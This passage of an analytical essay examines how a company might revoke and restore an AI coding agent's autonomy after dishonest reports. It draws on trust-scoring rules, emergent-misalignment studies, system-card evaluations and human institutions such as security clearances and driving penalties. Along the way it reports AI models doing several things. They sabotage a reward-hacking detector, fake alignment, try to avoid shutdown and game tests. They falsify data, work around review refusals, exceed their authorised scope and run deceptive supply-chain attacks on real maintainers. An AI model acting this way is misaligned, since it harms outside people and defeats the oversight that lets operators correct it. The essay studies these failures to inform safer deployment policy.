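If all operations have equal weight, a new agent needs 49 clean ones to pass 0.98. An agent with 99 clean operations followed by one violation also passes, with a score of 100/102, or 0.9804. As written, the rule could demote an agent for a violation and make it eligible for promotion immediately afterwards. An agent that committed one violation in every 100 operations, the rate the software company considers unacceptable, could keep qualifying. Two violations among the last 100 operations would block promotion until one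 dropped out of the record. Either counting only the operations since the demotion or giving the violation much more weight would mostly fix this.

Li and colleagues tested the whole system on real models. They built 332 scenarios with deceptive web pages, apps and desktop screens, such as a pop-up that offers a discount in exchange for a social security number. Ten models took unsafe actions in 56–79% of scenarios without the system and in none with it. The system also reduced 14 models' harm scores to zero on AgentHarm, an existing set of harmful requests.

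These results don't show whether the demotion and promotion rules work, because Li and colleagues never switched those rules on and off separately. The system also labels untrusted content and has the verifier check it before the agent may act on it, and these safeguards could account for the whole improvement. The scenarios tested whether outsiders could mislead an agent or use it for harm, not whether an agent would misreport its own work.

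### How AI models treat a teammate that fails

Deployers often use AI models to check other AI models, so how a model responds to another's failures can affect who loses authority. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied this with six real models in a survival game. Four agents each know the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes only if an agent volunteers a password made from all four answers. An agent can pay one of its four coins to check another puzzle. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random.

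Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when its answer would be wrong. Chen measured trust by how much less the three agents paid for checks than the same model did with no memory of earlier games.

With a teammate that was always right, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 to 0.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also cut their checking by more than half. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks only a little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7.

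The models resumed much of their checking after a teammate failed. When the teammate was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.5 checks in the games where the teammate's answer was right. After a single failure in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, up from 7%, while the Claude models spread their checks over the whole team. Deployers face a similar choice when they revoke autonomy, since they can restrict the copy that misbehaved or every agent around it.

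Trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and it fell further when failures came close together. After two failures in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit. After two failures four games apart, that share was 24%, about the same as after one failure, even though the second of these failures was more recent. A CUSUM also gives clustered acts more weight than scattered ones, which is a mistake if one confusing instruction caused both failures, and the models had little way of knowing whether it had.

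The models also differed in how they weighed a good record. By the end of the game series, Opus was less suspicious of a teammate that had been reliable before its two failures than of one that had failed at the start. GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro were more suspicious of the teammate that had been reliable first. If a company lets an AI monitor decide when to restrict an agent, its policy may therefore depend on which model it uses as the monitor.

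Gemini Flash never learned to trust its teammate and had the lowest score in every condition, including when the teammate never failed. When the teammate sometimes failed, Gemini Flash averaged 0.7–1.2 coins per game, compared with 2.6–3.3 for GPT-5.1, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. It kept paying for checks but seldom acted on the results.

Chen concludes that requiring maximum checking is not a safety policy, which is true where delay does harm, as it did by design in this game. Extra checking does much less harm for a coding agent whose bug fixes can wait until the next morning. Gemini Flash was one of the two smaller models, so its indecision may have come more from limited ability than from distrust. GPT-5.4-mini formed little trust but outscored Gemini Pro, which formed a lot, in four of the five conditions with failures. Each of those conditions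 had only ten runs per model, and the teammate's wrong answers were not intended to deceive.

### How long an agent should wait for its authority

Most of the latest proposals would lower an agent's authority automatically. *Soei* (2026) sets out five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent would lose its level for a type of task if its measured performance fell below a threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. This scheme is an untested proposal, as is *The Agentic Company OS*, in which only a human may raise a trust level. *The Agentic Company OS* also prevents AI agents from changing the recorded trust levels, a precaution that any automatic system would need.

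Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, make their rule asymmetric in a way that avoids TRAP's blind spot. They count each failure more heavily than each success and recalculate the agent's permissions at every step. If an agent succeeds with probability ρ and each failure counts ω times as much as a success, its trust score settles around

ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

When each failure counts three times as much as a success, an agent that is right 90% of the time scores 0.75. A coding agent that reports honestly on 99.9% of tasks would score 0.997, and one that does so on 99% would score 0.971. Permissions depend on the score itself, not on how fast it changes, so a slow decline eventually triggers a cut. The researchers tested the design only in a numerical simulation. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) uses real language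 models, but it scores actions one at a time and doesn't test how an agent's standing authority should fall and recover.

Even without live tests, the company can calculate how easily an agent could regain its authority under each restoration rule. Suppose it has restricted the coding agent after one confirmed dishonest act, checks every task and restores the agent's authority after an unbroken run of honest reports. A rule modeled on TRAP would require three good daily readings, which cover about 20 tasks. SAFEFLOW's threshold would require 98 clean tasks if only those after the act count. Wald's test would require about 254 clean tasks to offset one act.

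| Clean tasks required | Approximate wait | Acceptable agent passes at the first attempt | Unacceptable agent passes at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 days | 98% | 82% |
| 98 | 2 weeks | 91% | 37% |
| 254 | 5½ weeks | 78% | 8% |

These figures use the same rates as before, 1 dishonest act per 1,000 tasks for an acceptable agent and 1 per 100 for an unacceptable one. When dishonest acts are this rare, three good days in a row are almost no evidence that an agent is acceptable. The longest wait filters out most unacceptable agents if they behave the same under restriction as without it. An agent that is honest only while a person approves its merges would pass all three waits.

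The longest wait also depends on investigating flags. If every flag from the company's monitor restarted the count, an acceptable agent would have about a 29% chance of completing 254 tasks on the first attempt, and most such agents would spend months under restriction.

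## Whether small lies by AI models predict serious misconduct

A record of false test reports helps the software company estimate how often its agent will file them. The company may worry more about serious misconduct, such as the agent copying customer data to an outside server. Counting minor acts helps estimate that risk only if they predict major ones.

### One disposition or separate habits

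Small lies and serious misconduct could come from a single disposition. If training has given a model a general tendency to put finishing the task above what its user wants, that tendency could lead it both to make a false report and to steal a password. Training may instead have produced separate habits. For example, if some training tasks happened to reward false reports and none rewarded stealing passwords, the agent might learn to do only the first.

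A count of false reports helps predict serious misconduct only if the same disposition causes both. Suppose persistent deceivers commit a serious act on 1 task in 1,000, and acceptable agents on 1 in 100,000. With the company's 1% prior that an agent is a persistent deceiver, the chance of a serious act on a given task is about 1 in 50,000. If one disposition causes both kinds of act, one confirmed false report raises that chance to about 1 in 10,000, and three raise it to about 1 in 1,100. If the habits are separate, the chance stays at about 1 in 50,000 however many false reports the company finds.

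A company that thinks the two explanations are equally likely and explain the false reports equally well should average their results. After three acts, the average is about 1 in 2,150, still 23 times the starting figure. So the company can treat small lies as a warning without being sure of a shared disposition.

### When training on one kind of misconduct spreads

The best evidence for a shared disposition comes from experiments that train a model to do one bad thing and then look for others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including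 some in favour of AI enslaving humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the further-trained model's rate was about 6%. The researchers called this spread emergent misalignment.

Two variations are useful for a deployer. In one, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it to teach a security class. That model gave almost no misaligned answers, so the code itself did not cause the spread, which seems to have come from supplying bad code to someone who hadn't asked for it and didn't know about it. In the other variation, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. About half of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned when the marker was present, compared with fewer than 0.1% when it was absent, so a tester who didn't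 know about the marker would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, is closer to the company's situation because it concerned reward hacking, which means gaming the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen because the cheats worked on them. One cheat was to end the test program early with the code that signals success.

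As the model learned to cheat, its scores on the researchers' other tests of misalignment got worse. It also did two things that nobody had trained it to do. It tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking in 12% of the runs where it was given work on that tool. In about half of its responses to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning showed it pretending to share its developers' aims.

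Training a model to cheat on trivial tasks can lead to more serious misconduct. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of gaming harmless tasks, such as writing poems. Afterwards, the model sometimes tried to avoid being shut down.

Later experiments showed that emergent misalignment was common but easier to prevent or reverse than it first seemed. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, including models with as few as half a billion parameters. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) traced much of it to a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters, and found that training on a few hundred good examples restored an affected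 model.

The most important of these results for a deployer who counts dishonest acts comes from the Anthropic study. The researchers repeated the training but told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on over 99% of the tasks, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. Two agents could therefore cheat equally often even though one is far more dangerous. The deployer can't tell from the false reports which kind it has, though the developer might be able to.

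The researchers in these experiments also induced the misconduct deliberately, and a released model goes through much more training. That training may stop the misconduct in some settings but not in others. When the Anthropic researchers gave their cheating model ordinary safety training on chat conversations, it behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent.

### Two OpenAI models on the same 54,218 tasks

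If the same disposition causes both minor and serious misconduct, a model that commits fewer minor acts should also commit fewer serious ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows a rough test of this by comparing GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks its staff had given Codex and kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn. Both models then regenerated that turn, with another AI model simulating the tools. A monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and graded any misconduct from 0 to 4.

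Most misconduct in this kind of work gets a low grade. OpenAI gives overstating confidence and overclaiming success as examples. Grade 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Grade 4 is for acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has seen grade 4 only in false alarms and in artificial tests of the monitor.

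Serious flags, at grade 3 or above, fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra, a drop of 53%. In OpenAI's figures, flags at grades 1 and 2 also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, a drop of 30%, or about 3,200 tasks. This contradicts one critic's claim that these grades were almost exactly as common for both models, which would mean that training had removed the worst acts without reducing the everyday ones.

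Minor flags fell by less than serious flags, as the critic said, but the difference is uncertain. The counts of serious flags, 73 and 34, are so small that the true drop could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so the two kinds of flag may have fallen by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI later ran a similar comparison on 50,319 tasks with a third model, GPT-6 Sol.

| Comparison | Minor flags (grades 1–2) | Serious flags (grade 3 or above) |
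|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 19.46% to 13.62% of tasks | 0.135% to 0.063% of tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | 19.67% to 14.80% of tasks | 0.131% to 0.083% of tasks |

The three models rank in the same order on both measures, as we would expect if a shared disposition caused both kinds of behavior. But they all come from one developer, which may have improved everything at once. Some kinds of misconduct also did not follow this order. Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, and GPT-6 Sol received more for moving data out of the systems it worked in. The software company would worry most about these kinds of acts.

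OpenAI's other tests found improvements of very different sizes.

| Conduct tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Worked around a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Tried to get around a command that Codex's automatic review had refused | 5% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels, in a test by the outside evaluator Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

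This pattern worries Greenblatt because, when specific kinds of misconduct fall from a high rate to almost zero, training may have suppressed those behaviours without changing the motive behind them. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvements came from general techniques that OpenAI had been developing for much longer. Greenblatt still guesses that Astra is better aligned than Sol, but wants outsiders to check how OpenAI achieved the improvement. The improvement does not guarantee that later versions will be well aligned, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests.

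### Why one test found 0% and another 12%

The largest improvement was on a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope. OpenAI built it after models taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. In ExploitGym, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. For the new test, OpenAI picked the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the string in the systems that ran the test, where a well-behaved model would not look.

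OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In the system card, Sol's rate at maximum reasoning effort is higher, at 55.4% initially and 59.6% in a later run of a slightly changed test. Astra's rate stayed at zero throughout, even though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time and so had a strong incentive to cheat.

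The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, got a very different result. It placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Astra targeted outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs, it attempted supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that other people rely on. It invented identities to deceive the software's maintainers and made useful contributions first to gain their trust.

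UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives a higher rate than the system card, perhaps because the later count covered different scenarios.

The wording of the instructions explains part of the gap between OpenAI's result and UK AISI's. When UK AISI ruled out internet access more clearly in its instructions, the rate fell from 12% to 0.4% (2 of 500 runs). This fits OpenAI's view that misconduct in coding work comes partly from models assuming they may do anything nobody has expressly forbidden. Safeguards don't explain the gap, because both organizations tested Astra without its usual protections against hacking.

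But OpenAI's test didn't expressly forbid using the planted string either, so the kind of temptation probably matters too. Taking an answer from the system that runs the test is a typical form of cheating. OpenAI did not train Astra on this test, but it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. An open-source project on the internet is less obviously off limits. Astra is also better at hacking than Sol, which may have made long attacks more attractive.

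Together, these results are the best evidence against a simple link between small lies and serious misconduct. In OpenAI's tests of honesty, Astra misrepresented its coding work about a quarter as often as Sol, but it attacked outsiders more often in UK AISI's simulations. A company choosing between the two by the honesty of their reports would therefore pick the model that attacked more often. A model that commits one kind of serious misconduct also doesn't necessarily commit others. UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found no confirmed sabotage by four other models, although two of them often refused to help with such research.

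### What zero failures in n trials proves

A result of 0% always leaves room for some misconduct. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misconduct in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. If the coding agent gives 50 honest reports in a row, its true rate of false reports could still be as high as about 6%, or one in 17.

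Neither model received a grade 4 flag in OpenAI's 54,218 tasks, so the rate of such flags for each is probably below 1 in 18,000. The acts themselves could be more common than the flags. If the monitor catches only half of them, the upper limit on their rate is 1 in 9,000. For the planted string, OpenAI reports a rate of 0% but doesn't give the number of trials in the text. If there were no cases in 300 trials, the upper limit would be 1%, and with none in 1,000 it would be 0.3%.

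The bound holds only for situations like those in the test, and Apollo's label experiment shows that a small change to the prompt can make it invalid. In the basic version, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another version, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. At the first rate there would have been about 34 cases, so chance can't explain the difference. The second result gives a bound of 0.015%, but the rate in the basic version was roughly ten times higher. Similarly, a bound of 0.3% from OpenAI's scope test would be compatible with the 12% that UK AISI found.

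Repeating similar trials helps less than the formula suggests. OpenAI notes that its scope test used only two planted services. If trials on the same service tend to have the same result, and the average correlation across all trials is even 0.1, then 1,000 trials provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. The bound on how often Astra would attack some other service is then about 26%. A company testing its coding agent would learn more from a few checks on each of many kinds of task than from hundreds on one kind.

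### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers mostly measure it by reading the model's written reasoning, so they miss cases where the model recognises a test without writing that down. Apollo found that Astra remarked on being tested in 41.1% of runs at one high setting of reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the maximum. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of runs at the lower setting. Transformer, an AI news site, reported concerns that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass tests.

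Good test results can be almost worthless as evidence if an agent knows when it is being tested. An unacceptable agent might misbehave on 20% of the tasks it believes are real and on none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, its chance of completing 100 tests without misconduct is about 1 in 38,000, so a clean record is still very informative. If it recognises 99% of them, the chance is 82%, and a clean record is very weak evidence. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, partly because of the model's awareness of being tested and partly because the testing lasted only three days.

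OpenAI tried to correct for this in its coding simulation, where Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer grade 3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the whole improvement. But the correction only accounts for awareness that a model writes down, and Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

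Bad test results can also mislead, because a model may misbehave when it believes a test isn't real. In UK AISI's tests, other AI models simulated every outside system, and Astra sometimes noticed their mistakes. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the 12% rate overstates the danger to real ones.

A real incident suggests that this excuse deserves little weight. In July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations during UK AISI's own hacking tests. UK AISI reviewed 122 runs and found that agents had gone beyond the permitted scope in 10. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol.

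Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. As in the original, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that its targets are simulated.

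Evaluation awareness therefore weakens the evidence from good test results more than the evidence from bad ones. A model that tends to misbehave has a reason to hide it during a test, but a model without that tendency has little reason to attack anyone. The software company can avoid much of the problem by checking the agent's finished real work. In the original records OpenAI used for its simulation, models showed awareness of being tested in only 0.76% of tasks.

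### Which small acts are most worth counting

Concealment seems to be the minor act that best predicts serious misconduct. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, bad code led to wider misalignment when the assistant kept quiet about it, but not when the assistant supplied it openly. Dishonesty also differed more between OpenAI's two models than minor misconduct in general did. Sol was flagged for minor misconduct only 1.4 times as often as Astra, and for serious misconduct 2.1 times as often. But Sol made misleading claims about coding work four times as often, and failed to admit that a search tool was broken ten times as often.

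These ratios measure how well each act distinguishes Sol from Astra, not how well it predicts serious harm. They also come from tests that OpenAI designed to provoke dishonesty, and Astra may have recognised some of them as tests.

Sol tried to get around an explicit refusal by Codex's automatic review in 5% of runs. In most of those it retried something similar, but in 0.3% of all runs it exploited a gap in the review system. The number of mild attempts is a poor guide to the number of serious ones, even though the two differ mainly in how far the agent goes. When OpenAI repeated the test, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 7.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.3%, but each exploited the gap in 0.3%.

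An overconfident claim with no sign of concealment is the weakest evidence because it is so common. Astra received a minor flag of some kind on nearly one task in seven. Cheating on tests is also widespread. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports it in every one of the institute's evaluations of hacking ability.

This ranking is plausible but far from established. The training experiments support it only indirectly, and the comparisons between models cover a few systems from one developer. A direct test would follow many models in real work to see whether those that conceal small failures later commit more serious acts. Until then, the company could count an open overclaim only against the permission it concerns, such as merging code without approval, and count a concealed act against all of the agent's permissions.

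## How people and institutions withdraw trust from people

Employers, security agencies and regulators often have to decide whether to keep trusting someone who has misled them. They have used their rules for decades, longer than any rule for AI agents has existed. Psychologists have also measured how individuals react to being misled, and the managers who write a deployer's policy probably share those reactions.

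### Whether trust recovers after a lie

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 people play a seven-round trust game. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants saw the partner's choice even when they had kept their money.

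Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants also received a false message from the partner promising to return $12. Some participants later received a promise of better conduct, an apology or both. The researchers' estimates imply that, among those who received neither, about 89% would eventually pass the money again if the partner had not lied, but only 52% would if the partner had lied but otherwise acted the same way.

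A promise to return $9 every time raised passing in the third round by 58 percentage points if the partner had not lied before, but by only about 7 points if the partner had. The promise had no significant effect in the long run, and the apology had none at any stage.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, but seven rounds are too few to establish this. Participants saw only four good rounds before their last decision, and the long-run figures are extrapolations with a wide margin of error. Still, people who had not been lied to regained their trust faster, and the gap between them and those who had been lied to grew from 15 points in the fourth round to 36 in the sixth.

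The deceived participants' caution may have been justified. Passing the money earns more on average than keeping it only if the partner returns $9 in over two-thirds of rounds. By the last round, the partner had behaved badly twice and well four times, which gives a beta reputation score of 0.625, just below that threshold. A score that gave recent rounds more weight would have favoured passing.

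### Mistakes and dishonesty

People judge the same act very differently depending on whether they attribute it to incompetence or dishonesty. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a filmed interview with an accountant whose former colleagues accused her of filing a false tax return. In one version she had not known the tax rules, and in another she had broken them on purpose. She then either apologised or denied responsibility.

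When an accused woman faced a charge of incompetence, viewers rated her integrity higher if she apologised (5.3 on a seven-point scale) than if she denied it (4.3). When the charge was dishonesty, they rated her integrity lower if she apologised (2.7) than if she denied it (4.4). In a pilot study, an unproven accusation of dishonesty cut her average integrity rating from 5.1 to 2.1 before she responded.

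A second study, with 444 students, added an official finding of guilt or innocence. When the accusation was dishonesty, the average ratings were as follows.

| Official finding | Her response | Integrity (1–7) | Willingness to hire (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | Apology | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Guilty | Denial | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Innocent | Apology | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Innocent | Denial | 5.3 | 5.7 |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, viewers rated an accountant who falsely denied her guilt almost as high in integrity as one who confessed, although they were less willing to hire her. Until she was found guilty, the denial would have helped her. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that managers create stronger incentives for honesty. A deployer could do this by setting a lighter penalty in advance for an agent that discloses that it skipped a test.

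Kim and colleagues argue that people expect an honest person never to act dishonestly, but a dishonest person to act honestly much of the time. One dishonest act therefore seems to prove that someone is dishonest, while one honest act is only weak evidence that they are honest. In terms of Bayes' rule, people treat a dishonest act as having a very large likelihood ratio in favor of dishonesty.

This intuition is half right for AI agents. Honest reports are weak evidence, but acceptable agents sometimes file false reports, and the software company assumes a ratio of only 10 for a confirmed dishonest act. The cause of a false report is also often unclear, and a manager who has to guess whether the agent was careless or dishonest may reach opposite decisions from the same log.

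### How people react when a machine errs

People also seem to forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with nearly 2,400 participants. Some forecast how well business students would do, and others ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Each participant then chose whether to base a cash bonus on the forecasts of a statistical model or those of a person, usually themselves.

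The model's forecasts were more accurate than the humans' in every study. The human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it beat the human. Seeing the human's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce the tendency to choose the human.

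This loss of confidence was partly reasonable, because participants had expected far too much of the model. In the largest study, those with no experience of the task expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. Their mistake was to drop the model without asking whether people did any better. They expected to rank 17 states exactly right themselves, but the human average was about two.

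*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people often prefer a machine's judgement to a person's. The two findings are compatible if people trust a machine at first and then abandon it after a visible error. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output slightly. Letting engineers edit the coding agent's changes before they merge might likewise keep them from demanding full revocation. However, these studies used simple forecasting models, none of which misled anyone.

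A manager who followed these instincts would probably revoke the agent's autonomy at the first confirmed lie, and perhaps at the first honest error. With the company's numbers, revoking after one dishonest act is right for payment code but slightly too early for ordinary product code. The instincts fail mainly because they leave out the stakes and who would do the work instead. If engineers also sometimes write "tests passed" without running the tests, the company should compare how often the agent does this with how often they do.

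### How the US government judges security clearances

A security clearance lets a person see classified information, and losing one can end a career. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4, set the criteria for US clearances. They cover 13 areas of concern, from foreign influence to debt, but don't specify a number of incidents at which a person loses access.

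Dishonesty comes mainly under Guideline E, on personal conduct. Grounds for concern include deliberately giving an employer false information, a pattern of dishonesty or rule violations, and breaking a written commitment made as a condition of employment. The guideline is strictest about the vetting itself, and a person who refuses to answer investigators truthfully will normally lose their security clearance or be denied one.

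An official called an adjudicator then weighs these concerns against the rest of the person's record, an approach the guidelines call the whole-person concept. The adjudicator considers how serious the conduct was, how often and how recently it happened, what motivated it, and how likely it is to recur. A recent or recurring pattern can disqualify someone from a clearance even if no single incident would. A single serious incident can also be enough, even if it is old.

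Several of the mitigating conditions in SEAD 4 would be useful to a deployer. A false statement may be less concerning if the person promptly tried in good faith to correct it before anyone confronted them. Claude Opus 4.5 would not meet that condition, because it admitted skipping work only after Greenblatt asked. Concern may also ease if the act was minor, long ago, infrequent or the product of unusual circumstances, or if the allegation was unsubstantiated or came from an unreliable source. SEAD 4 also bars adverse action based solely on an examiner's reading of a polygraph chart.

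The adjudicator also has more options than keeping or revoking the clearance:

- continue it with a warning that further incidents may lead to revocation
- continue it with conditions that reduce the risk
- suspend it until the inquiry is finished

The last option lets an institution decide whether to leave the person with access today before it has established what they did. The company can do the same by requiring approval for merges as soon as the monitor flags a report. That monitor flags an acceptable agent on 0.48% of its tasks, or about once a month. If each inquiry took a day, an acceptable agent would be restricted for only about one day a month.

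Security clearance adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Some doubt always remains, so applying this rule literally would leave nobody with a clearance. In practice, it works like a very high estimate of the harm from letting an untrustworthy person keep a clearance, which lowers the probability of untrustworthiness at which revocation is worthwhile. A deployer should copy the rule only where letting an untrustworthy agent keep its autonomy would be similarly harmful.

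Judging each case on its merits makes it hard for outsiders to tell how often the system is wrong. This problem has become more pressing as agencies have changed how they collect evidence. Executive Gov, a news site, reported in 2026 that continuous vetting has replaced periodic reinvestigations for defence contractors' staff. Automated checks produce alerts, and staff must update a questionnaire every five years. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that contractors have asked for data on how officials handle and resolve those alerts. A deployer that relies on judgement should record the same data for its agents, including how many flags it upheld and how long each restriction lasted.

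### Acting on weak signals

Clearance rules mostly apply once someone has found a specific problem. Insider-risk programmes, which try to prevent theft and sabotage by employees, often have to act on less evidence. The best-known advice is in the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division. It recommends establishing a baseline of normal behaviour for employees and networks, so that departures from it stand out. It also tells employers to monitor and respond to suspicious or disruptive behaviour from the hiring process onwards, rather than wait for a serious incident.

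An employer can respond to a weak signal without punishing anyone, by talking to the person, looking more closely at their activity or reducing unnecessary access. CERT also recommends positive incentives, because heavy-handed monitoring can cause the resentment it is meant to detect. The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a similar guide, which it updated in September 2026 with new case studies (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*).

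For the coding agent, a weak signal might be a sudden drop in the time between finishing an edit and reporting that the tests passed. The drop doesn't prove dishonesty, but it is a good reason to check the next 20 reports instead of the usual sample. If the extra checking is random within that period and every result goes into the record, it gathers evidence faster without biasing it.

### Penalty points for drivers

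Driving licences are a familiar example of a fixed limit. In Great Britain, a driver who collects 12 penalty points within three years normally loses the licence for at least six months. The number of points depends on the offence.

| Offence | Points |
|---|---|
| Speeding | 3–6 |
| Using a hand-held phone | 6 |
| Driving without insurance | 6–8 |
| Failing to tell the police who was driving | 6 |

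Concealing the driver's identity carries at least as many penalty points as any ordinary speeding offence, and usually twice as many. Otherwise, a driver facing three points could gain by staying silent. Drivers lose their licences at six points during their first two years, much as a deployer might put a new model version on probation. The most serious offences, such as dangerous driving, bring a ban regardless of how many points the driver has.

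Even Britain's fixed limit of 12 penalty points for drivers gives offences different weights, lets points expire, sets a lower limit for new drivers and makes exceptions for serious acts. Courts may also spare a driver who would suffer exceptional hardship, and thousands of people drive legally with 12 points or more. The parts that remain fixed let every driver work out how close they are to a ban.

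The limit is the same however far someone drives. Suppose the police catch a careful driver speeding once in ten years on average, for three points each time. The chance of four such offences in a given three-year period is about 0.03%. For an equally careful delivery driver who covers five times the distance, it is about 6.6%. A company would make the same mistake if it applied one monthly limit to a busy agent and a quiet one. It can avoid this by counting dishonest acts per task.

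Points systems seem to change drivers' behaviour, at least for a while. *Driving licenses based on points systems*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, combined studies from many countries and found that accidents, injuries and deaths fell by 15–20% after a system's introduction, but that the effect wore off in under eighteen months. New systems often arrive with publicity and extra policing, which may explain part of the initial fall. The fading also fits deterrence theory, in which a penalty works only while people expect to be caught.

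### The suspension of Cruise's driverless cars

Regulators have withdrawn autonomy from a machine after its operator failed to give them complete information. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, after several incidents, including a collision with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet during an investigation, and Cruise agreed.

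On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver, with immediate effect and no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver aboard.

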